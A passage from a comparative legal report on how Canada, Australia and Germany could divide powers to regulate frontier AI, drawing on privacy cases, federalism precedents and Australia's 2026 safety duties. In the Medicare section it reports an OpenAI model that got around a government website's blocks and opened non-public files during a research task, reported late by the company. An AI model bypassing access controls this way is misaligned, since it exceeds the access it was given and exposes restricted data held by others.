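Both cases have continued. Clearview applied to the Supreme Court of Canada on April 20, 2026 for permission to appeal the British Columbia ruling, and the parties had filed their arguments by early June, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). Alberta's Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for October 9, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021). Clearview has also challenged a similar order in Quebec, where the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the surface* found no decision on the main issues.

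### A model trained abroad and offered online

The same four commissioners have applied their laws to a general-purpose model. Their report, *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, May 2026), examined the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, because it had no office or employees in Canada. The commissioners disagreed because OpenAI had trained its models partly on Canadians' personal information, and they considered this work "inextricably connected" to the service it later sold. Quebec's commission added that an invasion of privacy occurs where the person lives.

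These are regulators' findings, not court rulings, but the British Columbia Clearview decision supports them. They give less support to the sample law's duties on training. Privacy law protects residents' information, so OpenAI's training affected people in Quebec directly, whereas a safety law concerns what a model might do later. If a developer trained a model in Texas and had no Canadian customers, Quebec could show little connection to the training except that a catastrophe could reach Quebec, as it could anywhere else. Quebec therefore probably could not order the training run to stop.

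Quebec would be in a much stronger position once the developer offered the model to people there. It could require safety tests as a condition of selling in the province, make the company report incidents that harmed residents, and fine it if it did not comply. It could also ask for evidence about how the company trained the model. A developer unwilling to provide it would have to stay out of the Quebec market. A company with many paying customers in Quebec would lose substantial revenue, but there would be little effect on one that gives away its model's weights.

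Enforcement is harder when an order reaches beyond the province. In 2025 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000 on the social media company X for failing to comply with an order about an intimate image. X had blocked the image only in Canada. It then asked a court to review the order, according to CANTECH Law's *X challenges global ‘blocking order’* (2025). *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, November 2026) reported that X had persuaded a British Columbia tribunal that a provincial law could not be used to order it to delete such an image.

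Canadian courts have sometimes issued orders that apply outside Canada. In 2017 the Supreme Court upheld a British Columbia judge's order that Google remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. But the judge made that order in a lawsuit, not as a tribunal applying a provincial statute. A province that wanted to withdraw a model would be safer ordering the developer to block access within the province, though users could get around the block.

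British Columbia has also had trouble getting information from OpenAI about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The province's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and OpenAI asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to review that order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Holliday reported that the company wanted the court to end the investigation (*OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation*, 2026).

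The provincial government sued OpenAI in California in September. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked an American judge to send other lawsuits over the shooting to Canada, where most of the witnesses are (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). Lawsuits can compensate victims and may bring out documents, but they come after the harm and do not replace a duty to report incidents.

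### When Ottawa permits a model and a province forbids it

Suppose a federal statute lets the national regulator approve a model for release after reviewing the developer's tests. The regulator approves a model, and Quebec then bans its use in the province because it gives dangerous medical advice. The developer argues in court that the federal decision should prevail.

The judge would first check whether both laws were valid. Quebec's ban is probably valid because it concerns health and consumer safety. The judge would then ask whether anyone could obey both laws. The developer could do so by blocking the model in Quebec, because the federal clearance allows the model's release but does not require it.

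Whether the ban defeats the purpose of the federal statute may depend on which federal power Parliament used. Federal law, for example, lets adults grow up to four cannabis plants at home. Quebec banned home growing, and in 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that ban. Parliament had relied on its criminal law power, which lets it prohibit conduct but not create a positive right to do what it leaves legal. If the clearance were likewise an exception to a criminal prohibition, Quebec's ban would almost certainly stand too.

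The developer would have a better case if Parliament had intended to guarantee access to the model. In a 2001 case, federal law let non-lawyers represent clients for a fee before the immigration tribunal, while British Columbia reserved such paid work for lawyers. The Supreme Court ruled that the federal law prevailed because Parliament wanted people at these hearings to have affordable help from someone who might know their language and culture. A federal AI statute under the trade power could declare that businesses across Canada must be able to use any model the regulator has cleared. Parliament would have to make that purpose clear, since permitting a model does not by itself show an intent to guarantee access. It would also have to defend the statute as trade law, which would be difficult if its main purpose were public safety.

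If Ottawa instead prohibited a model that Quebec allowed, nobody could use the Quebec law as a defence. For frontier safety, Canada's rules therefore tend to favour the stricter government. This protects the public if either government makes a mistake, but it also lets one province keep out a useful model that federal experts consider safe.

### Similar laws, a joint regulator or common standards

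Governments could reduce such conflicts by agreeing in advance how to share the work. Under PIPEDA, the federal privacy law, cabinet can exempt businesses in a province that has a "substantially similar" law. It did this for Quebec in 2003 and for Alberta and British Columbia in 2004. The provincial law then governs what most businesses do with personal information inside the province, but PIPEDA still applies when the information crosses the province's border.

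OpenAI argued that the federal and British Columbia commissioners could not both have authority over it, because the provincial statute does not apply where the federal one, PIPEDA, does. The commissioners answered that activity within British Columbia is exempt from the main part of PIPEDA, and that the two statutes were meant to work together.

But similar laws can produce different results. Scassa explains in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings* (2026) that, once OpenAI had added safeguards, the federal commissioner accepted its argument that people had implicitly consented to the use of their data, and considered the complaint conditionally resolved. The laws of British Columbia and Alberta do not recognise that kind of consent, so the commissioners there found that OpenAI was still breaking the law. Quebec's commission found OpenAI largely non-compliant.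 The joint investigation took about three years, and by the end OpenAI had replaced both models it covered.

A frontier AI law could use the same kind of exemption for safety plans and annual reports. Exempting testing would be riskier, because a dangerous model that passes one province's weak test can harm people anywhere, whereas a weak privacy law mainly harms that province's residents. Parliament could reduce the risk by listing the dangers that every province's tests must cover and letting cabinet cancel an exemption.

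A joint regulator would avoid having two sets of officials judge the same model. Parliament and a provincial legislature cannot transfer their law-making powers to each other, but the Supreme Court has let Parliament give administrative powers to a board that a province created. Each legislature could therefore pass its own statute and appoint the same agency to enforce it. A developer would register once, and if a court held that the federal statute did not support a halt order, the provincial statute still might. Politics is the bigger obstacle. The joint securities regulator that the Supreme Court approved in 2018 never opened, and the body preparing it closed in 2021.

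Common standards require less of governments, because each keeps its own law and regulator. The provinces and Ottawa could agree on one definition of a serious incident, one reporting form and one set of tests, and accept each other's test results. They could do this without settling who has the power to regulate frontier AI, but any of them could later change its own rules.

### Shared jurisdiction or fragmentation

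In Policy Options, Pelletier argued that AI, like health care and the environment, is well suited to shared jurisdiction. He thought the federal and provincial governments had "no choice but to work together" on standards for the whole country. He did not want every advance in technology to fall automatically under federal control.

Naglie, a former policy adviser in Ontario's finance ministry, is more worried about what happens when governments fail to work together. In a memo that the C.D. Howe Institute, a Toronto think tank, published in January 2026, he warned that businesses, especially small ones, would have to meet several sets of rules to sell in what is economically one market. His examples are the different privacy laws in Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, and the separate rules that governments are writing for their own purchases of AI. He proposes a federal baseline, with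 common forms for risk assessments and incident reports that every province would accept. The Committee on Internal Trade, which brings together the federal, provincial and territorial governments, would coordinate the work. (The memo gives Naglie's own views, since the institute does not take positions.)

Naglie's warning is convincing for a small company that sells software to hospitals in several provinces, although he does not estimate the cost. His warning matters less for the sample law, which covers a few large developers. These developers already face different reporting deadlines in California and New York, and can meet both by following the shorter one. Contradictory rules on what a model must do would be a more serious problem, because following the stricter rule would not satisfy both.

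Pelletier and Naglie both want common standards, but they differ on who should lead. Pelletier hoped that Quebec and the other provinces would "assume real leadership". Naglie notes that intergovernmental committees tend to drift unless someone can enforce their decisions, so he would make some federal money conditional on provinces aligning their rules.

Quebec would probably resist that condition. The provincial government's 2017 policy on relations with the rest of Canada, *Quebecers, Our Way of Being Canadian*, called for respect for Quebec's powers and for limits on federal spending in provincial fields. The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which the government had asked for advice on AI, recommended in *Prêt pour l'IA* (2024) that Quebec pass its own framework law and have an independent authority apply it. That advice does not bind the government, but it shows that its advisers have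 not assumed that AI law must come from Ottawa.

An exemption like PIPEDA's might not satisfy Quebec either, because the province announced its court challenge to PIPEDA a month after the federal cabinet had exempted Quebec businesses.

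## National and state powers over AI in Australia

Australia's national parliament could pass nearly all of the sample law without any state's agreement. It has no general power over criminal law and no residual power like Canada's, so it must rely mainly on section 51 of the constitution, which lists about 40 subjects. These include corporations, external affairs, communications, overseas and interstate trade, and defence. The courts have read most of these powers broadly.

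Most of the powers in section 51 are concurrent, so the states can make laws on the same subjects. An Australian judge only has to decide whether a federal statute has a sufficient connection with a subject in section 51, while a Canadian judge has to decide what the statute is really about. A statute with a sufficient connection is valid even if it is equally about something else.

In the 1970s, for example, the company Murphyores held Queensland leases to mine mineral sands on Fraser Island, but it needed federal approval to export the sands. The minister wanted to consider an inquiry into the environmental damage, although section 51 does not mention the environment. In 1976 the High Court, Australia's highest court, unanimously allowed this because a ban on exports is a law about overseas trade, whatever the minister's reason for refusing a permit. Canada's Supreme Court was much stricter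 in the 2023 impact assessment case, where it objected that ministers could stop a whole mine because of a small risk to fish.

### The Engineers case

In its first two decades, the High Court protected the states more than it later did. It held that the national and state governments were largely immune from each other's laws, and that the constitution implicitly reserved some subjects for the states. Then an engineers' union sought a federal award, a binding set of wages and conditions, against 844 employers. Three of them belonged to the Western Australian government, so the court had to decide whether the federal Parliament's power over interstate labour disputes extended to a state's own businesses.

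In the Engineers case of 1920, the High Court of Australia held by five votes to one that the national parliament's power over interstate industrial disputes extended to disputes involving state government employers. Four of the judges wrote jointly that courts should give the words of each federal power their natural meaning, without first setting subjects aside for the states. Justice Frank Gavan Duffy dissented. Judges have followed the decision ever since.

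The federal Parliament may regulate many things the states do, but it may not prevent them from functioning as governments. On this principle, the High Court in 1947 struck down a federal law that would have forced state governments and city councils to bank with the national government's bank.

### Conflicts under section 109

Section 109 of the Constitution makes a state law invalid to the extent that it is inconsistent with a valid national law. Australian courts find inconsistency more readily than Canadian ones. In the 1920s New South Wales set a working week of 44 hours, while a federal award set one of 48. Clyde Engineering docked the pay of a worker named Cowburn who worked only 44 hours. The company could have obeyed both laws by giving him the shorter week on full pay. But in 1926 the High Court held that the award was meant to settle working hours completely, so a state law on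 the same subject was inconsistent with it.

If a national AI statute were a complete code for frontier models, it would "cover the field", and New South Wales could not add a stricter test or ban a model the national regulator had cleared. In Canada, a Quebec ban on a federally cleared model would probably stand. The Australian parliament can also state in a law that it does not intend to cover the field, and courts usually respect such a clause. A drafter of the sample law would therefore have to choose between one national standard and a minimum that the states may exceed.

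### Work Choices and the corporations power

Section 51(xx) gives Parliament power over "foreign corporations, and trading or financial corporations formed within the limits of the Commonwealth". The Commonwealth is the formal name for the Australian federation and its national government. For most of the 20th century, national labour law relied on the power over interstate disputes. In 2005 John Howard's government used the corporations power to pass the Work Choices statute, which directly regulated corporations' relations with their employees and displaced most state labour law in that area. The government expected the statute to cover up to 85% of Australian employees.

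The states and several unions challenged the statute. They argued that the power covered a corporation's dealings with outsiders, such as customers and competitors, but not with its own staff. They also pointed out that voters had repeatedly refused to give Parliament more power over labour.

In 2006 the High Court upheld the statute by five votes to two. The majority held that Parliament may regulate a corporation's activities, functions, relationships and business, and the conduct of the people it acts through, even if the law does not concern anything distinctive about corporations. They thought the failed referendums were of little help in interpreting the constitution. Justices Michael Kirby and Ian Callinan dissented. They feared that Parliament could now control almost anything a corporation does, including in areas such as health and education that the states had always run.

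The dissenters' prediction is largely right, which is why the sample law would be easy to support in Australia. Parliament could require a corporation to register before training a frontier model, publish and follow a safety plan, test the model, report incidents, and stop training when the regulator orders it to. Parliament would not have to show that the law concerns trade as a whole, or that catastrophic risk is real, as Canada's Parliament would under its criminal law power. The law would be within Parliament's power even if it set the threshold for a frontier model badly.

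The corporations power is especially well suited to regulating foreign developers. It covers any corporation formed outside Australia, so it does not matter whether an American laboratory trades or operates as a non-profit. A corporation formed in Australia is covered only if it is a trading or financial corporation, which courts decide mainly by looking at what it does. In 1979 the High Court held by four votes to three that football leagues and clubs were trading corporations because of the money they earned. In 2001 a federal appeal court reached the same conclusion about the University of Western Australia, so the power probably covers many other Australian universities.

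The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting Direction No. 3.1* (2023) includes advice for federal drafters on referring to constitutional powers in legislation and on trading or financial corporations.

### Treaties and events abroad

Section 51(xxix) gives Parliament power over "external affairs". In the early 1980s Tasmania's Hydro-Electric Commission was building a dam on the Gordon River that would have flooded a wilderness on the World Heritage List. The state government supported the dam. The national government had joined the UNESCO convention that protects such places, and in 1983 it passed a statute and regulations to stop the work.

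The High Court ruled for the national government by four votes to three. Justices Mason, Murphy, Brennan and Deane held that Parliament can pass a law to carry out a treaty on any subject, including one otherwise left to the states, as long as the law is suited to that purpose. Chief Justice Harry Gibbs, dissenting with Justices Wilson and Dawson, objected that the national government could gain power over almost anything by signing treaties about it. Canada avoided that result with the Labour Conventions decision.

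The next major test, also about labour, began in 1993, when Paul Keating's government used International Labour Organization conventions to set national rules on minimum wages, equal pay, parental leave and dismissal. Victoria, South Australia and Western Australia challenged the rules. In 1996 five of the six judges upheld most of them in a joint judgment. The sixth, Justice Daryl Dawson, had dissented in the Tasmanian case but accepted it as precedent and mostly agreed with the outcome.

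The 1996 judgment also set limits. A treaty must be specific enough to set out the general course governments should follow, and the statute must stay reasonably close to it. The court struck down a ban on "harsh, unjust or unreasonable" dismissals because the convention required only a valid reason and certain procedures. The judges also applied the 1947 protection, so Parliament could not decide whom the states employed in senior offices.

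A treaty with detailed rules on licensing training runs, testing models and reporting incidents would easily be specific enough to support national legislation. Australia's Parliament, unlike Canada's, could be sure of its power to implement the whole treaty, and it could impose the duties on universities, partnerships and individuals as well as companies.

No such treaty exists. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI binds countries that join it, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and lets each country choose its methods. A court might find it too general to support an order to halt training. The non-binding Paris declaration of November 2026 is closer to the sample law, but neither the Canadian nor the Dutch government lists Australia as a signatory. The High Court has not settled whether international concern about a subject is enough without a treaty.

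The external affairs power also allows Parliament to make laws about things that happen outside Australia, even without a treaty. Most of the High Court's judges accepted this in 1991, when the Court upheld a statute under which Australia could try people for war crimes committed in Europe during the Second World War. Parliament could therefore require a developer in Texas to report an incident there, even if the developer were an individual. Enforcing that duty would be harder if the developer had no staff, property or customers in Australia.

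### Communications, trade and defence

Global Legal Post suggests that Parliament might base AI legislation on section 51(v), which covers "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". In 1935 the High Court held, by five votes to one, that broadcasting was a "like service", rejecting a challenge by Dulcie Williams, who had been convicted of having a radio set without a licence. The internet fits at least as well, so Parliament could make it an offence for anyone to offer an untested frontier model online or upload its weights. The power does not depend on who runs the service, so it covers hobbyists. But it gives little support to rules for training a model on private computers before anyone offers it to the public.

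Parliament's power over overseas and interstate trade could support similar rules for sales. The minister could refuse an export permit for a model because of what it might do abroad, by the reasoning in the Fraser Island case. The power can also cover production. In 1954 the High Court accepted that federal regulations could control the slaughter of animals for meat exports, because conditions in the slaughterhouse affect the exported meat. A regulator could likewise impose safety rules on the training of a model intended for foreign customers.

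Courts have read the trade power more narrowly for trade within a single state, which section 51(i) does not mention. In 1965 the High Court let the national government license flights within New South Wales to keep aircraft from endangering each other, but not to promote an airline's business. The distinction between safety and business promotion would help an AI safety law if the government had evidence that a model sold only in Sydney endangered networks elsewhere. The trade power would still add little to the sample law, since the corporations power already covers a company's local sales.

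The defence power expands and contracts with the danger to the country. In 1950 Parliament passed a statute dissolving the Communist Party, and declared in the preamble that the party was a threat to the country's security. The High Court struck down the statute in 1951 by six votes to one, because Parliament cannot give itself power by asserting that a danger exists. In 2007 the court was more willing to accept a specific threat. It upheld, by five votes to two, a curfew and other restrictions that a magistrate had placed on Joseph Thomas, who had trained with al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. Six of the seven judges agreed that the defence power covers terrorism as well as attacks by foreign states.

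After the 2007 ruling, Parliament could probably use the defence power to require developers to protect weights from spies and to report models that help with weapons or attack essential services. It would need evidence of the threat, and the power would not support general supervision of companies that sell software to offices. The defence power is most useful for regulating developers that are not corporations, or as a second argument for the halt power.

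### Compensation and penalties

Unlike Canada's constitution, Australia's lets Parliament acquire property from a person only "on just terms", which usually means fair compensation (section 51(xxxi), in the Parliamentary Education Office's *Chapter I*). A developer ordered to halt a training run might lose hundreds of millions of dollars, but the government would gain no property from the order. In 2012 the High Court relied on this distinction between an owner's loss and a government's gain when it upheld plain cigarette packaging by six votes to one, although tobacco companies could no longer display their trademarks. An order to hand a model's weights over to the government would be more likely to require compensation.

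The regulator also could not itself find that a company had broken the law and impose a binding fine. Only a court can conclusively decide whether a company has broken the law, according to an official overview of the constitution on Right to Know. National regulators therefore ask a court to impose civil penalties, or send an infringement notice that the company may pay or contest. Parliament has no general criminal law power, but it can make the worst breaches crimes because it may attach criminal penalties to any rule it can validly make.

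### The remaining gap, and referral by the states

The corporations power does not cover individuals, ordinary partnerships or unincorporated research groups. It probably does not cover an Australian non-profit company that neither trades nor deals in finance. A state department is not a corporation, but a state-owned business may be. In 2015 the High Court held that Queensland Rail was a trading corporation, even though a Queensland statute declared that it was "not a body corporate".

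Parliament's other powers narrow this gap. Parliament could stop a hobbyist from releasing weights online or selling access to a customer in another state, and could follow a partnership's activities abroad. But without a treaty or a defence threat, it would have trouble making a non-profit group in Melbourne register or stop if the group trained a model on its own computers, used it only there and sold nothing. The gap is small as long as few people can pay for a frontier training run without forming a company.

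State parliaments could close the gap in national power by referring the matter to the national parliament under section 51(xxxvii) of the constitution. The national parliament could then legislate on it, but the law would apply only in states that referred the matter or later adopted the law.

Company law is the best-known precedent. In 1990 the High Court held by six votes to one that the national Parliament could not legislate for the creation of companies, because section 51(xx) covers only corporations already "formed". The states and the national government then passed matching laws, administered largely by national officials. Two later rulings undermined this scheme. In 1999 the court held that states could not authorise federal courts to hear state cases, and in 2000 it cast doubt on whether federal prosecutors could enforce state company law without some basis in national power.

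All six states then agreed to refer the matter, and the Corporations Act took effect in July 2001. The states referred a specific text and a limited power to amend it, so they knew what law they were permitting. New South Wales also stated in its referral act that it did not intend the federal Parliament to use this power mainly to regulate industrial relations. The referral was initially for five years, and the states have since extended it.

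A referral on frontier AI could work the same way. The states would refer the text of the sample law, with a power to amend the definition of a frontier model but not to regulate AI in state schools or hospitals. The terrorism referrals of 2002 and 2003 are an even closer precedent, because they let Parliament write one set of national offences that did not depend on who the offender was.

A state can refuse to refer a power to the national parliament. Western Australia, unlike the other five states, has not referred its power over private-sector employment, so state law generally covers a sole trader's employees there, while national law covers a company's. A refusal would matter less for frontier AI, because the national law would still bind companies in every state. Only unincorporated and non-trading developers in the state that refused would be outside the national law.

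### The guardrails proposal of 2024

In January 2024 the national government concluded that voluntary commitments by AI companies were not enough. Eight months later the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), which proposed ten duties, or "guardrails", for high-risk uses of AI and for all general-purpose models. Organisations would have to manage risks, test models before and after release, keep records, allow human intervention, give affected people a way to challenge decisions, and show that they complied before putting a high-risk system on the market.

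One proposal, similar to the sample law's duty to register, would have required any organisation training a very advanced model with potentially dangerous abilities to disclose the training run to the government. The paper did not settle what powers or penalties a regulator would have.

It set out three ways to make the guardrails binding. Parliament could amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework act that other laws would put into effect, or pass a single AI act with an independent regulator. The department modelled the last option largely on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which later failed.

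The paper listed the drawbacks of each option. Sector-by-sector reform would be slow and leave gaps, the framework act could not go beyond the laws that adopted it, and a single act might duplicate other rules and would need a regulator with new staff and skills. None of these drawbacks was constitutional, but the department defined developers as "organisations or individuals", a wider group than the corporations power covers. To include individuals, the act would have had to rely on other powers or a referral from the states.

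In November 2024 a Senate committee also recommended a dedicated law to regulate high-risk AI across the whole economy (iTnews, *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*).

### Why the government dropped the guardrails

The minister behind the proposal, Ed Husic, lost his post after the May 2025 election. The government replaced the guardrails with the National AI Plan, released on December 2, 2025, which relied on existing law. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources argued that Australia already had strong laws that applied to any technology, that regulators knew their own sectors best, and that this approach would be flexible and proportionate to the risk. The department also wanted businesses to feel confident about adopting AI. It promised more regulation if existing law proved inadequate.

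The government did not cite constitutional doubt as a reason for abandoning the proposal. It also did not raise such doubt in its response to the Senate committee, tabled on April 1, which repeats the argument about existing law (Australian Government, 2026). After Work Choices, ministers had little reason to doubt Parliament's power over AI companies, and any doubt about its power over individuals would have been a reason to narrow the proposal rather than abandon it. They could still have had private doubts, since governments rarely publish their legal advice.

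Husic gave ABC News (2026) a political explanation, saying the government "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He had lost his job and his policy, so he is not a neutral witness. A new act also faced domestic opposition. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until agencies had looked for gaps in existing law. After the plan appeared, the head of the Business Council argued that existing protections were among the world's best and warned against discouraging investment, according to Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*.

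The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, called reliance on older laws a "structural gamble" because AI's risks cut across privacy, competition, employment and national security. The criticism is especially strong for frontier developers, since the 2024 paper had itself found that many Australian laws apply to businesses that use AI rather than the companies that build it, and that regulators often act only after harm occurs.

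The plan did create one new body, the Australian AI Safety Institute. It monitors and tests frontier models, advises ministers and regulators, and works with similar institutes abroad. The government gave it $29.8 million over four years and said in April that the institute "will not be a regulator". Like the Canadian institute, it can therefore ask a company for a model but cannot require the company to provide it.

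### The Medicare breach and the November 2026 plan

Ministers were still defending the use of existing regulators in July 2026. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that AI safety would be pursued "through every relevant agency and regulator", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament who thought the government too passive.

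Later that month the prime minister announced national standards for AI, mainly on the energy and water that data centres use and on protecting the work of artists and journalists. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton also announced an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and expected Parliament to legislate the standards early in 2027. They planned to first take the approach to National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the heads of the state and territory governments.

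By then an OpenAI model had broken into a government website. On June 18, while researching public spending on medicines, it got around the website's blocks and opened non-public files in a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), the prime minister said the model had obtained no personal details. OpenAI reported the breach only in September, by email to a general public inbox.

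A parliamentary committee on AI had been set up in August at the opposition's suggestion. In October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also wanted security agencies to have early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company would support compulsory incident reports.

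On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies. Jacqueline So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them. Companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report incidents to the government
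- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt to updated standards as the technology changes

The plan covers the sample law's duties on safety plans, testing and incident reports, and goes further by letting outsiders assess the models. It would also bring significant penalties. But as announced, it does not include a register or a power to halt a training run.

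On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) notes that the recommendations include considering compulsory reports of misaligned behaviour and criminal penalties for the worst breaches. EconoTimes mentions a possible "failure to prevent" offence, under which a company could be punished for not stopping serious misconduct.

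The duties would reportedly go into the planned legislation on AI standards, but the government had not set a date for the bill when it announced them. The parliamentary committee finished its work later in November, making more than 40 recommendations and supporting the proposed regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also proposed conditions for companies that train advanced models in Australia.

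The decisions to drop the guardrails and to regulate frontier companies came less than a year apart, and the constitution did not change between them. The new duties are for "all frontier AI companies operating in Australia", almost all of which are corporations, so the government needs no referral to impose them. The main opposition party also treats the subject as national. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, called it "the responsibility of the Commonwealth Parliament".

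### What the states have done

An Australian state could probably pass the sample law. Each state's general power to legislate extends to people and events outside the state if they have even a remote and general connection with it. New South Wales could require OpenAI to report incidents that affect its residents. But the national statute now planned would override any such state law if the two conflicted, or if Parliament intended the national statute to be the only law on the subject.

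State rules on AI have so far dealt mostly with its use at work and in government. New South Wales has amended its work safety act to cover "digital work systems", which include algorithms, AI, automation, online platforms and software. An employer must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that workers' health and safety is not at risk when such a system allocates work. The employer must consider whether the system creates unreasonable workloads or performance targets, monitors people excessively, or discriminates.

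The amendments also let certain union officials inspect a digital work system if they suspect a breach of the safety act. Business groups objected that this could expose confidential information. A warehouse operator that uses software to set the pace of work has reason to worry about these rules, but they affect a frontier developer mainly as an employer. New South Wales could pass the amendments because the national labour statute, which displaces most state labour law for companies, expressly preserves state law on work safety.

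Australia's national government and the states agreed on a model work safety law in 2011, and each parliament decides whether to enact it. Every state except Victoria has done so. According to the April 2026 response to the Senate, a review of the model law is considering AI, and its recommendations will go to the ministers responsible for work safety. A model law can spread New South Wales' approach, but it cannot keep the laws uniform, since New South Wales changed its own act before the review had finished.

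Consumer law is coordinated more closely. Since 2011, the Australian Consumer Law has been a single text in a national statute. The national government applies it mainly to corporations, and each state and territory applies the same text as its own law to everyone else there. Refund rules are therefore the same whether the seller is a company or a sole trader. Under the National AI Plan, the national government would consult the states on minor changes to clarify how this law applies to AI.

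The sample law could copy that arrangement. The national act would bind companies, and state acts would apply its text to individuals, partnerships and non-trading groups. This might be easier to negotiate than a referral because the states would keep their powers. But enforcement would be harder, because the 2000 ruling on company law means national officials need a constitutional basis for any duty to enforce state offences. State officials could handle those cases, though few states would want to train their own experts in frontier models for a handful of unincorporated developers.

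The national government depends on the states more for data centres, because the states control most planning approvals. In July it promised to work with them on where to put large data centres. National law can still require a company to pay for its own electricity supply or to make its models available for testing, but a state can usually block construction by refusing planning permission.

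## Germany: federal, state and European Union powers over AI

Much of the sample law is already in force in Germany as European Union law. The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission enforces them. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, still determines who could fill gaps in the Act. It also determines which German authorities supervise the AI systems that the Commission does not, a question the federal government and the states argued about for most of a year.

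The Basic Law separates the power to pass a law from the job of enforcing it. The federal parliament, the Bundestag, passes most of the important statutes, but the 16 states usually enforce them. A federal AI regulator in Germany needs a constitutional basis of its own, whereas in Canada a valid federal AI law could simply set one up.

### The federation's power over economic law

Article 70 of the Basic Law leaves law-making to the states unless another article gives the subject to the federation, but the federation's lists of subjects are long. Article 73 gives it exclusive power over subjects such as defence, foreign trade and telecommunications. Article 74 lists the concurrent subjects, on which a state may legislate only as long as, and to the extent that, the federation has not. In Australia, by contrast, a state law on a concurrent subject remains in force until it is inconsistent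 with a national law.

The sample law fits best under Article 74(1) no. 11, the "law relating to economic affairs", which includes industry, trade, energy and banking. The Federal Constitutional Court reads this power to cover almost any rule about producing and distributing goods and services. In 1958 the court held that safety rules belong to the subject they are necessarily connected with, so a statute on testing guns and cartridges before sale was economic law. A state could object that the sample law is really about public safety, since the states make most police law, but a duty to test AI models before release is much the same kind of rule as the one on guns.

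Criminal penalties would rest on Article 74(1) no. 1, which covers criminal law. A university that trains a model and never offers it to anyone is harder to bring under economic law, and it could also rely on the Basic Law's protection of research. The Bundestag could still make it a crime for anyone to release a model with specified dangerous abilities.

Germany could also amend the Basic Law, as it did in 1959 to give the federation power over nuclear energy. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, where the state governments vote on federal laws.

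### When a federal law is "necessary"

Article 72(2) restricts several concurrent powers, including the power over economic law but not criminal law. The federation may use them only if, and to the extent that, a federal law is necessary in the national interest to create equivalent living conditions across the country or to preserve legal or economic unity. Until 1994 the article required only a "need" for federal law, and the Constitutional Court left that judgement almost entirely to the Bundestag. An amendment then tightened the wording and gave the states an express right to take the question to the court.

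Bavaria used that right to challenge a federal statute on the training of geriatric nurses. In 2002 the court struck down the rules for nursing assistants, because their work was not a healing profession, the subject on which the federation had relied. It upheld the rules for nurses, but examined their necessity in detail and interpreted each ground narrowly:

- The federation may act to create equivalent living conditions only if conditions in the states have drifted so far apart that they damage the federation's social fabric, or if there are concrete signs that this will happen.
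- Legal unity is at stake only if differences between state laws have consequences that neither the federation nor the states can accept.
- Economic unity is at stake if different state laws, or the states' failure to act, would seriously harm the economy as a whole.

The nursing statute passed on economic unity, because different training rules would have made it harder for nurses to work across the country.

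From 2013 the federation paid a childcare allowance, eventually €150 a month, to parents who kept a small child out of publicly funded daycare. Hamburg sued, and in 2015 the court unanimously held that the federation had no power to make the payments. A few states already paid similar benefits and others did not, but the court did not think this difference threatened living conditions or the economy. The ruling left the states free to pay the allowance themselves, and Bavaria did so the following year.

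The sample law would probably pass the test. A dangerous model released in Munich could damage networks in every state, whereas the Bavarian allowance had little effect on families in Hamburg. If each state wrote its own definition of a frontier model, a developer might also have to test the same product 16 times to sell it nationwide. The court accepted a comparable argument in 2014, when it upheld a federal levy that supports the film industry.

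The German test resembles provincial inability in Canada, but it is easier for the national government to meet in one respect. The states' failure to act can make a federal law necessary if the economy suffers as a result, while in Canada a province's inaction does not prove that it is unable to act. But the words "to the extent that" give the German court reason to examine each part of a statute. The federation could easily defend the duty to test before release, but it would have more trouble defending a detailed rule on how companies publish their safety plans if different state rules on publication would do no serious harm.

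### The Berlin rent cap

In February 2020 the city-state of Berlin passed a statute that froze the rents of about 1.5 million flats and, from later that year, required some landlords to lower them. A group of 284 members of the Bundestag asked the Constitutional Court to review the statute. Berlin relied on the power over housing that the states had gained in a 2006 constitutional reform.

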